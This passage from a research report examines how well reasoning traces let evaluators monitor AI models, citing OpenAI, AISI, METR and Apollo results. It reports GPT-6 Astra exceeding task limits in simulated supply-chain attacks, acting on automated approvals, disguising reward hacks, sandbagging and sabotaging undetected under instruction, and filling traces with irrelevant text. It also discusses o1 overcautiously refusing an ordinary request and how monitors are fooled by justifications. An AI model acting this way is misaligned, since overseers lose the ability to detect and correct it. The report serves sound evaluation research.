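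Reasoning is also not a sufficient record by itself. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent got the user's consent before acting. The agent sometimes relied on approval that the user gave in a later message, which the reasoning-only monitor could not see. Several apparent misses in this test were disagreements between the monitor and the grader over such cases.

### The effect of longer reasoning

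OpenAI also found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they reason for longer. This is plausible, since a longer trace is more likely to contain what the monitor is meant to detect. Evaluators can often influence the length, because many providers let users set a model's reasoning effort.

OpenAI studied the effect of model size by training a series of models with amounts of computation that spanned a factor of about 100, then comparing them at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires more computation and may mean slightly less capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance, and it tested capability only on mathematics,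 science and coding.

The benefit of reasoning traces also depends on how long the monitor reasons. When OpenAI let monitors reason for longer about runs of o4-mini, those with access to the model's chain of thought improved faster than those without. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore detect more with a strong monitor if the log includes the reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers also tried to obtain more reasoning after a run had ended. They kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in context and asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. The monitor then read the reasoning the model generated in response, which improved detection, especially for runs with little original reasoning. Detection improved less when the monitor received only the model's answer to the question, so much of the useful information was in the new reasoning.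 These results are preliminary. Evaluators could limit the method to runs that already look suspicious, but they would have to apply it while they can still restore the run's context.

### Knowledge and intent

A monitor can detect some serious misbehaviour without seeing the model's reasoning. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions would usually be incriminating enough by themselves, and gives sandbagging as a contrasting case. Even when the actions make clear what happened, a trace can contain evidence of what the model recognised about its instructions before it acted.

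The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found such evidence when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated the responses to every tool call, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI tested whether Astra would go beyond its assigned target and mount a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on.

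Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. After AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500, which suggests that unclear instructions contributed to the behaviour. If AISI had kept only the action record, a reader might have concluded that Astra had simply misunderstood the limits of the task.

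The reasoning makes that explanation less convincing. In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce the behaviour, Astra always considered the task's limits in its reasoning but often exceeded them. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

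Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. The ordinary transcript includes both the request and the reply. In some runs, Astra also noted in its raw reasoning that the reply was automated. Without that reasoning, a reader could think Astra had mistaken the reply for a person's approval.

The traces also showed that Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes identified actual inaccuracies in the simulation, which its actions alone would not have revealed. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as simulated, the results are much weaker evidence about how it would behave on a real network. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It noted that other models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before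 taking unsanctioned actions in real incidents, so a model's remark that its environment is simulated does not guarantee that it would behave well outside a test.

AISI later published higher figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The article does not explain why Astra's rate is more than twice the one in the system card, so the exact frequency is uncertain, but the evidence about what Astra's reasoning contained doesn't depend on it.

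How far this shows intent is debatable. A trace that states a limit is good evidence that the model had processed the limit. It is weaker evidence of why the model exceeded it, because the model's stated reason may not be what caused the action. For many decisions, it is enough to know that the model had processed the limit. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model exceeded a limit it had correctly described knows that explaining the limit more clearly may not fully fix the problem.

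### When the full trace made a monitor worse

In another AISI test, reported by the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), the monitor did worse when it was also given the reasoning trace. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, read records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when given the actions and the full reasoning trace.

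Exame adds that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. If there were only a few dozen records, chance could account for some of the difference. Exame's report also contains no false-positive rates, so the monitor may have flagged fewer records overall when it received the reasoning, including fewer innocent ones. But even if its false-positive rate fell to zero, its g-mean² would be only 0.49. The action-only monitor would score higher than that unless it flagged about 40% or more of innocent records.

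AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. It had used an OpenAI monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. Similar blind spots could well be part of the explanation, but the same monitor caught 81% of the violations from the actions, so it could recognise most of them. The reasoning must have changed its judgement of actions that it would otherwise have flagged.

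This could happen because the monitor accepts the agent's justification. A trace that describes an action as harmless, or as within the spirit of the task, gives the monitor a reason not to flag it. OpenAI's own tests provide some evidence for this. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a reward hack as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI thought that Astra's milder wording contributed to its lower score at short reasoning lengths, but attributed most of the difference to where the monitor drew the line. A long trace might also simply distract the monitor from a few important tool calls.

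Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the reasoning while keeping the actions the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar design for a simpler task, in which five language models judge an assistant's recommendations. Only the account of the assistant's work changes, while the recommendation and the evidence stay fixed. One version includes a false claim that the assistant checked the requirement its recommendation violates. The same method could be applied to AISI's records to show whether the monitor's recall depends on the justifications or only on the length of the text. Repeating the test with a monitor from another developer would help show whether the relationship between the two models matters.

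This comparison shows that adding a reasoning trace to a monitor's input can lower its recall, so evaluators should measure the effect for their own monitor and task. It doesn't establish that evaluators are better off without reasoning, because it is a single comparison of unknown size, and the results from OpenAI's suite and METR's experiment both suggest the opposite. Evaluators can also run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the full record, and have a person review any run that either version flags. The combined recall cannot be lower than that of the action-only monitor on the same runs, though there will be more false positives to check.

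### Reference answers and weak monitors

Tests of monitors often supply information the monitor would not have in ordinary use, such as the correct answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a monitor's apparent skill at checking reasoning comes from such help in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Three leading models answered 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Eight models, including one of the three that wrote the solutions, then acted as monitors, judging whether a solution contained an error.

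Yeadon and colleagues scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Without the reference answer, the monitors averaged 0.637. When the researchers supplied the answer and certified it as correct, the average rose to 0.796. The table shows where the improvement came from.

| Type of solution | Number | Effect of supplying the certified answer |
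|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no error in the reasoning | 130 | Share correctly left unflagged rose from 0.655 to 0.757 |
| Wrong answer | 83 | Recall rose by 0.299 |
| Correct answer, error in the reasoning | 24 | Recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030) |

A monitor can infer that a solution contains an error somewhere if its final answer doesn't match the reference. This comparison doesn't help with the 24 solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, and there is no evidence that the monitors got better at finding the errors in them. A rule that flags a solution only if its final answer is wrong would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset, which is higher than the average monitor's, but it would miss all 24 of these solutions.

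The 24 cases matter because they resemble reward hacking, in which the result is acceptable but the method is not. They are also the weakest part of the data, because only two involved a serious failure in the argument for the final answer. In most of the others, the model made a mistake in a side remark, corrected it later, or made a numerical error that did not affect the answer. None of the cases involved deliberate deception. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often monitors would miss deliberate cheating.

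Yeadon and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by changing only the reference answer. They gave monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were correct. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no reference answer. In more than half of the cases where a monitor had previously located the first error exactly, it now passed the solution. The two best monitors were just as vulnerable as the weaker ones.

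This could easily happen in a real evaluation, because answer keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. Giving a monitor the grader's verdict along with the transcript might have a similar effect, though they did not test that. An evaluator checking whether a successful run was honest would do well to have the monitor judge it at least once without being told that the run succeeded.

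Even an accurate answer key doesn't help a monitor that cannot follow the subject. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked open-weight models to analyse computer code for security weaknesses. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and the reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, one of the open-weight models, the jury matched the human rating 42% of the time, while rating every analysis as correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

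The jury was much too lenient, rating only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect across three models. It unanimously accepted one analysis claiming that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in some programming languages, could make a program write beyond the memory reserved for it. That problem cannot arise because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. A human expert who received the same material rejected the analysis, so the jury failed even though the record contained enough information for a competent reader.

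In a second study, Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could recognise when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor was right on every case in a small set, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The test therefore gives no evidence that the reasoning helped. To show that a trace improves detection, researchers also need to report how accurate a monitor or a simple rule is without it.

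### Summaries and full traces

Most outside evaluators receive summaries of a model's reasoning, so they would benefit most from an experiment that tests how well the same monitor detects misbehaviour in the same runs, once with summaries and once with full traces. No such experiment appears to have been published. Li and colleagues treat summaries and full traces as separate kinds of evidence and leave comparing them to future work.

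Li and colleagues suggest that a summary may omit expressions of doubt, abandoned approaches and corrections, and may make the reasoning appear more coherent than it was. If a monitor is checking whether the model considered a shortcut, an abandoned approach could be the evidence it needs. But a summary that leaves out an agent's justifications might sometimes help a monitor that would otherwise accept them.

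The available evidence is indirect. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Algaba and colleagues on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In that study, the value of summaries and traces varied substantially with how strong the reader was and whether it could see the original question. But predicting correctness is a different task from detecting misbehaviour. METR's small gain from Claude's summaries is more relevant, though METR had no full traces from Claude to compare them with, and its monitors were already catching most of Claude's side tasks.

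A developer with access to its models' raw reasoning could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. An outside group could also run it on an open-weight model by generating its own summaries, although these might differ from the ones commercial providers return. Until someone runs it, evaluators have no sound basis for applying a detection rate measured on full traces to logs that contain only summaries.

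## What a full reasoning trace can leave out

Developers testing their own models, and outsiders testing open-weight ones, can read the full reasoning trace rather than a model-written summary that may omit parts of it. But even the full trace may lack the fact a reader most needs, because something can influence a model's answer without appearing in anything the model writes.

### Complete, faithful and informative traces

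A trace is complete when the log contains all the text the model generated before it acted. It is faithful to the extent that the text reflects what caused the answer or action. It is informative when a monitor can use it to tell whether the model did what the monitor is checking for. A trace can have any of these properties and lack another.

Suppose the agent in the leap-year run has opened the reference solution and is about to copy it. If its whole trace at that step is "A century is a leap year only if 400 divides it, so I'll add that condition", the trace is complete but not faithful. If the trace is "The patch fits, applying it", it is faithful, but a monitor that sees only the reasoning cannot tell that the patch was the official answer. If the trace is "This is the official fix, and I'm copying it because I'm nearly out of steps", the stated reason is hard to believe because the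 agent has used only 5 of its 50 steps, but the monitor can still flag the copying.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to test because nobody has an independent account of what caused the model's answer. Researchers address this by introducing a cause themselves.

### The hint experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

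1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The researchers ask the question again and add a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to D, because there the hint appears to have changed the answer.
4. They check whether the trace from the second attempt mentions the hint. A language model usually does the checking, since a search for the word "professor" would also count passing remarks that had no effect on the reasoning.

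The score is the percentage of switched answers whose traces mention the hint. If the model switches its answer on 40 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces, it scores 25%. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek R1 scored 39%. In most of the runs where the hint changed the answer, the full trace contained an argument for the new answer and no mention of the hint.

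An answer key left among a task's files could influence a model in the same way as the professor's opinion. If so, a trace that reads like an independent solution is weak evidence that the model solved the problem independently.

### Hints that shape the reasoning without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava object that this test measures whether a model reports a known influence, not whether its written reasoning matches the process behind the answer. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network at once, so any written account of it has to leave things out. They would call a trace that omits the hint incomplete, but not necessarily false.

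The researchers first repeated the standard test on three small open-weight models, and at least 80% of the traces failed it for every type of hint. Among other tests of the failed traces, they then replaced each trace with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had been contributing to it. By this measure, more than 20% of the failed traces contributed to the answer in many of the settings, and as many as 60% did in one.

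A further experiment tested whether the hint acts through the written steps. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace the model wrote without the hint, and c_h the trace it wrote with it. The experiment uses only traces c_h that never mention the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

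To measure the indirect effect, the researchers give the model the plain question together with the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. Suppose p is 10% with the original question and trace. If p rises to 35% when they swap in the other trace, that trace carries part of the hint's influence, even though the hint doesn't appear in it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint apparently changed the steps the model wrote, and those steps shifted the answer.

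This is good evidence that traces can influence the model's answer, rather than being added after the model has settled on one. But the finding does not hold everywhere. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect was negative when the hint came as metadata attached to the question, meaning the trace made the hinted answer slightly less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many runs of each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k switched runs mentions the hint:

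faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of switched runs and c is the number that mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, faithful@k reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the hint was shaping the reasoning all along and that more attempts gave the model more chances to mention it. That inference is weaker than it looks, because faithful@k rises with k whenever any run mentions the hint. If 2 of 20 runs mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@5 is already 0.45. The judge model also found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found, although the results of the other tests held when the researchers excluded every trace containing words from the hint.

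Even if Zaman and Srivastava are right, their argument helps a researcher studying how models reason more than an evaluator trying to detect a hint's influence. The evaluator has one trace and does not know which hint to look for, and steps shaped by the hint look the same as steps that were not.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A reader who checks a trace by following its argument may assume that, if each step is sound and the answer is right, the model reached the answer by those steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests how often right answers come with sound steps, using artificial school mathematics in which a program can check every line.

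A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and of certain organs in each manatee, then asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The program checks that each step uses the right quantities, that the model has already defined them, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step answers the question. In one example, two different quantities both equal 21, so a trace that adds the wrong one gets the right number but still fails the check.

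Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and valid worked solutions. Correct answers and valid traces almost always went together on problems of that length, but less often on longer ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. More than half of those traces contained no error of form or arithmetic, so a casual reader would probably have accepted them. Luck may explain part of this, since a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

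They then damaged the worked solutions before training on them. In one version they shuffled 10% of the words and symbols in each solution's sentences, and in another they paired each problem with another problem's solution. Neither resulting model produced a valid trace.

| Solutions used in training | Correct answers, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
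| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The shuffled traces evidently helped the model, because on long problems it was as accurate as the model with valid traces and far more accurate than the model with unrelated ones. A trace can therefore help a model even if it is not an argument that a person could follow to the answer.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. An evaluator can't infer anything about Claude or GPT-6 from the 31.6% rate. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because the gap appeared on problems harder than those in training, and evaluators often choose tasks for their difficulty.

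### When a model has to reason in writing

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons to expect the important parts of a model's reasoning to appear in its trace, even though the model can leave out so much. Some tasks require the model to write its reasoning down to succeed, and on others it tends to do so even though it could manage without.

The necessity comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes information through a stack of layers in one direction. A result computed in the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as text, when the model writes a token and the lower layers process it at the next step. The trace works as a form of memory, and any chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out has to pass through it.

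A reader has stronger grounds for trusting a trace when the model needs to write out its reasoning than when it only tends to. A model that cannot carry out a complicated plan without writing must either leave usable information in the trace or fail. The tendency can weaken for many reasons. Korbak and colleagues mention a model that detects that someone is monitoring its reasoning, and a training penalty for long traces that leads a model to skip important steps.

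OpenAI found support for the argument from necessity when it gave GPT-6 Astra secret mathematics problems to solve during an ordinary programming job. Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens of output for each problem. A monitor that could read the whole record detected the extra work every time, though it had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics.

Even where the argument applies and the trace must contain some of the reasoning, the incriminating part may be elsewhere, and a person may not be able to understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expected traces to stay readable by default because models learn from human writing. AISI has since found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear.

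Many of the behaviours evaluators look for also require little reasoning. A model can copy a repair from an open file with almost no reasoning, and it needs very little to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question it could have answered correctly. A clean trace is therefore poor evidence against sandbagging on short questions. It is better evidence against a scheme that an agent would have to plan over hundreds of steps.

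### Reasoning that leaves no text

How much reasoning a model must write down depends on how much it can do without writing. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs could let models do more reasoning without writing it down. In a looped model, for example, the same layers process the model's internal state several times before it produces the next token. Each extra pass allows more consecutive steps of reasoning, which leave a trace only in the model's activations. A model with enough passes might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

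In late summer 2026, a news report suggested that OpenAI had moved in this direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but, according to Infobae, gave no details and did not deny that OpenAI had used greater depth in training.

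OpenAI writes in its system card that it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra has more control over its reasoning trace than earlier models. That statement does not settle whether Astra uses internal loops.

Astra can do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and measured their difficulty by how long they take people. Astra had an even chance of solving problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra can do a far wider range of tasks without a trace than earlier models.

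Mathematics is convenient for such a test, and the figure may be quite different for planning or deception. Still, an evaluator who had good reason to assume that one model could not do something without writing about it may not have good reason to assume the same of its successor.

### Control over the reasoning trace

A model's tendency to reason openly is more reassuring if the model has little ability to do otherwise. Researchers measure this ability as controllability, the share of attempts in which a model changes its reasoning trace as instructed. OpenAI uses more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason entirely in lower-case letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem.

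Longer traces are harder to control, so a fair comparison needs traces of similar length. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. AISI found a similar change in its own test, where Sol complied in 48% of cases and Astra in 93%.

In one example, OpenAI asked the models to identify an official from a nickname and told them to think about anything except the question. In their traces, GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the instruction and then the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk in a quiet room, then answered correctly. The log contains everything Astra wrote, but a monitor would learn nothing from it about how Astra reached the answer.

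Controllability is only a warning sign. In these tests the model is doing what the user asked, and a model that can change its trace when instructed may never do so otherwise. Part of the increase could reflect better obedience to unusual instructions. But low controllability used to be a reason to take traces at face value, and that reason largely no longer applies to Astra.

OpenAI does not know why controllability rose. In Astra it increased especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, which had not happened with previous models. Korbak and colleagues had warned that grading the reasoning itself could make traces less faithful, but OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of this kind took place. OpenAI also found that controllability rose along with the model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. The two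 increases may share a cause, or a model that relies less on its trace may be freer to write something else in it.

### Shorter traces and weaker monitoring

OpenAI reports that monitorability fell substantially from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. At most trace lengths, a monitor that reads only the reasoning does worse with Astra than with Sol. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter traces at the same effort setting, leaves out or softens the evidence the monitor needs, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When Astra's traces are long, most of the gap disappears.

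In a few tests, the gap remained at every length. One test added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent medical reason, much as in the hint experiment. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. An evaluator who assumed that the trace always reveals more than the final answer would have looked for the opinion's influence in the trace instead of the final answer.

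OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to avoid detection. The model could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

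The caveat is fair for evasion, since a model that can evade when instructed to may never do so otherwise. It does not apply to the shorter and emptier traces, which OpenAI observed without any such instruction. In an intermediate case, from one evaluation, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning shortened the reasoning disproportionately.

OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* similarly reports that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. The argument from necessity therefore still applies to Astra, but to fewer tasks.

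The next version did not reverse the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He concludes that such monitoring has lost its value where it matters, or soon will. That goes further than the evidence, and he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI says that more declines of this size would soon make it much less confident that its present systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

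### Evaluation awareness that is never written down

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning trace. Evaluators often search traces for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and treat the remaining runs as if the model had believed the situation was real. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model openly indicated that it was being tested in about 13% of its interactions with an automated auditor. Anthropic then looked inside the model and found that representations of ideas such as fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. These representations were active when the model received a series of emails that Anthropic had invented to tempt it into blackmail.

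When Anthropic suppressed these representations, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test influenced some of the model's behaviour even when the model did not say so. It did not conclude that the model was secretly malicious. Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models with the representations suppressed, and Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made ethical principles more prominent in the model's processing.

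Suppressing a representation can have side effects, so the experiment doesn't measure exactly how much the awareness mattered. But it shows that counting written remarks underestimates evaluation awareness by an unknown amount.

Written remarks about being tested have become more common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a very high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the very high setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

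OpenAI tried to correct for models' awareness of being tested in a simulation of 54,218 tasks based on its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had made such a remark. The tasks with written remarks were therefore not producing the improvement, but the filter cannot remove tasks in which a model recognised the simulation and wrote nothing about it.

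A change in the rate of written remarks is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may recognise more tests, or it may mention them more often. A fall would be just as ambiguous, and a developer might easily mistake it for progress.

### How much a clean trace should reassure an evaluator

The value of a clean trace depends on how often the trace would have contained a warning if something had been wrong. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a leaked answer influenced a result, and the model mentions such influences in 25% of the cases in which they occur, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints. If it never mentions an influence that was absent, then:

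chance of influence, given a clean trace = (0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

The full trace has hardly changed the estimate. If the model mentioned such influences 95% of the time, the same calculation would give about 0.6%. An evaluator who doesn't know how often the model mentions them for the behaviour in question can't tell how reassuring the trace is.

Reading more traces helps only if the omissions vary from run to run. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. In one, sampling more runs usually produced a mention of the professor, but in the other two it did so less than half the time. When the hint was in the metadata, more runs made little difference in any model, so reading many traces would have been little better than reading one for detecting the hint.

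Empty traces need separate treatment. A monitor that searches for suspicious reasoning will find none in an empty trace, so a harness may count the run as clean even though the trace contains no evidence either way. As Astra produces more empty traces, an evaluator who counts them as clean could report that behaviour has improved when the model has only written less.

A trace that shows no sign of the suspected misbehaviour is most convincing when the evaluator has shown that the model could not have carried it out without writing about it. Showing that the main task requires long reasoning is not enough, because the misbehaviour may be easier than the task. The evaluator can test this directly by switching off the model's written reasoning and checking whether it can still carry out the misbehaviour. OpenAI can do this with Astra but has no plans to offer that setting to users.

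## What can be concluded when part of the record is missing

Evaluators can still draw some conclusions when reasoning traces are missing or may omit something important. However, finding a behaviour is much stronger evidence than failing to find it. One verified incident proves that the model sometimes behaves that way in that setup. A search that finds nothing proves little unless the evaluator knows what share of real cases it would have caught. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card: "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

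How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for coding agents that delete databases. A few incidents may be enough to establish the danger. Because deletions are rare, people can check every flag by hand, so the evaluator can concentrate on not missing any. A claim about how common a behaviour is, or whether it causes agents to succeed, requires good estimates of both the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

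A flag is not a confirmed incident until someone has checked it. Both methods METR used to look for reward hacking by o3 had very high false-positive rates. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) describes a reply, flagged as deceptive, in which o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application. In its reasoning, o1 had wrongly concluded that writing the plan would be cheating, and OpenAI did not consider this deception as such. Without the trace, a reviewer would have seen only an odd refusal.

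### An upper limit when a search finds nothing

When a search finds nothing, an evaluator can still calculate how common the behaviour might be. Let r be the true rate, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs, and let d be the monitor's recall. The monitor catches a real case in a given run with probability r × d, since the behaviour has to occur and the monitor has to flag it. The chance that it catches nothing in n independent runs is:

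(1 − r·d)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when r × d is small, the limit is:

upper limit on r ≈ 3 / (n·d)

| Recall | Upper limit after 500 runs with no cases found | Runs needed for an upper limit of 1% |
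|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 0.81 | 0.74% | 370 |
| 0.49 | 1.2% | 612 |
| 0.10 | 6% | 3,000 |

The middle two recall values come from AISI's test of a monitor with and without reasoning traces, and the last is invented to represent a very weak monitor. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. The formula also applies if the monitor raises false alarms, as long as reviewers correctly dismiss them. If reviewers confirm one real case, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

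Small samples can easily miss rare behaviour even when recall is perfect. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo Research test. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test 500 times would have a 43% chance of seeing no falsification.

Recall is often the least certain number in the calculation. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour on a scale whose highest level, severity 4, covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. In its simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks, the monitor flagged no severity-4 behaviour by Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor had perfect recall, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour would be about 1 in 18,000 tasks for each model. But OpenAI notes that this level has only ever come up in false alarms and synthetic tests, so the monitor's recall on real cases is unknown.

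Even a measured recall can be uncertain. A monitor that caught 8 of 10 known cases has an estimated recall of 0.8, but with so few cases the 95% lower limit is 0.49. A cautious evaluator would use 0.49, which raises the upper limit after 500 runs from 0.75% to 1.2%. Because this result combines two 95% limits, its overall confidence is guaranteed to be only 90%.

The runs must also be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually are not, because they share the same instructions, files and opportunities to cheat. If the 500 runs consisted of six attempts at each of about 83 tasks, and all the attempts at a task always turned out alike, the evaluator would have only 83 independent observations. The limit for a recall of 0.81 would then rise from 0.74% to about 4%.

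### Cases that the monitor never catches

The formula treats every real case as equally easy to catch, but a monitor may catch nearly all cases of one kind and none of another. Suppose researchers test a monitor on 100 known cases of cheating. In 81, the agent opened a leaked answer file, and in the other 19 it reproduced an answer it had memorised in training. The monitor reads only the actions, so it catches all 81 of the first kind and none of the other 19, which gives it a recall of 0.81.

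An evaluator then uses the monitor on a benchmark with no leaked files, where using memorised answers is the only way to cheat. The monitor flags nothing in 500 runs, and the formula gives a limit of 0.74%. After 50,000 runs it would give 0.0074%. Neither limit is valid, because the monitor's recall on memorised answers is zero, and more runs do not change that.

The solution is to calculate a separate limit for each kind of case, using the monitor's recall on that kind. If the recall is zero, there is no limit to report. Evaluators may have good reason to expect recall to differ between kinds of case. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a study of whether a monitor could tell when models used clues to answer otherwise infeasible questions. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to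 detect that the model had used it. Recall could be much lower for a simple shortcut.

### Transcripts missing for a reason

Losing transcripts by chance does little harm. If a disk fault destroys 25 of 500 transcripts at random, the evaluator can calculate the limit from the remaining 475. With a recall of 0.81, the limit rises only from 0.74% to 0.78%.

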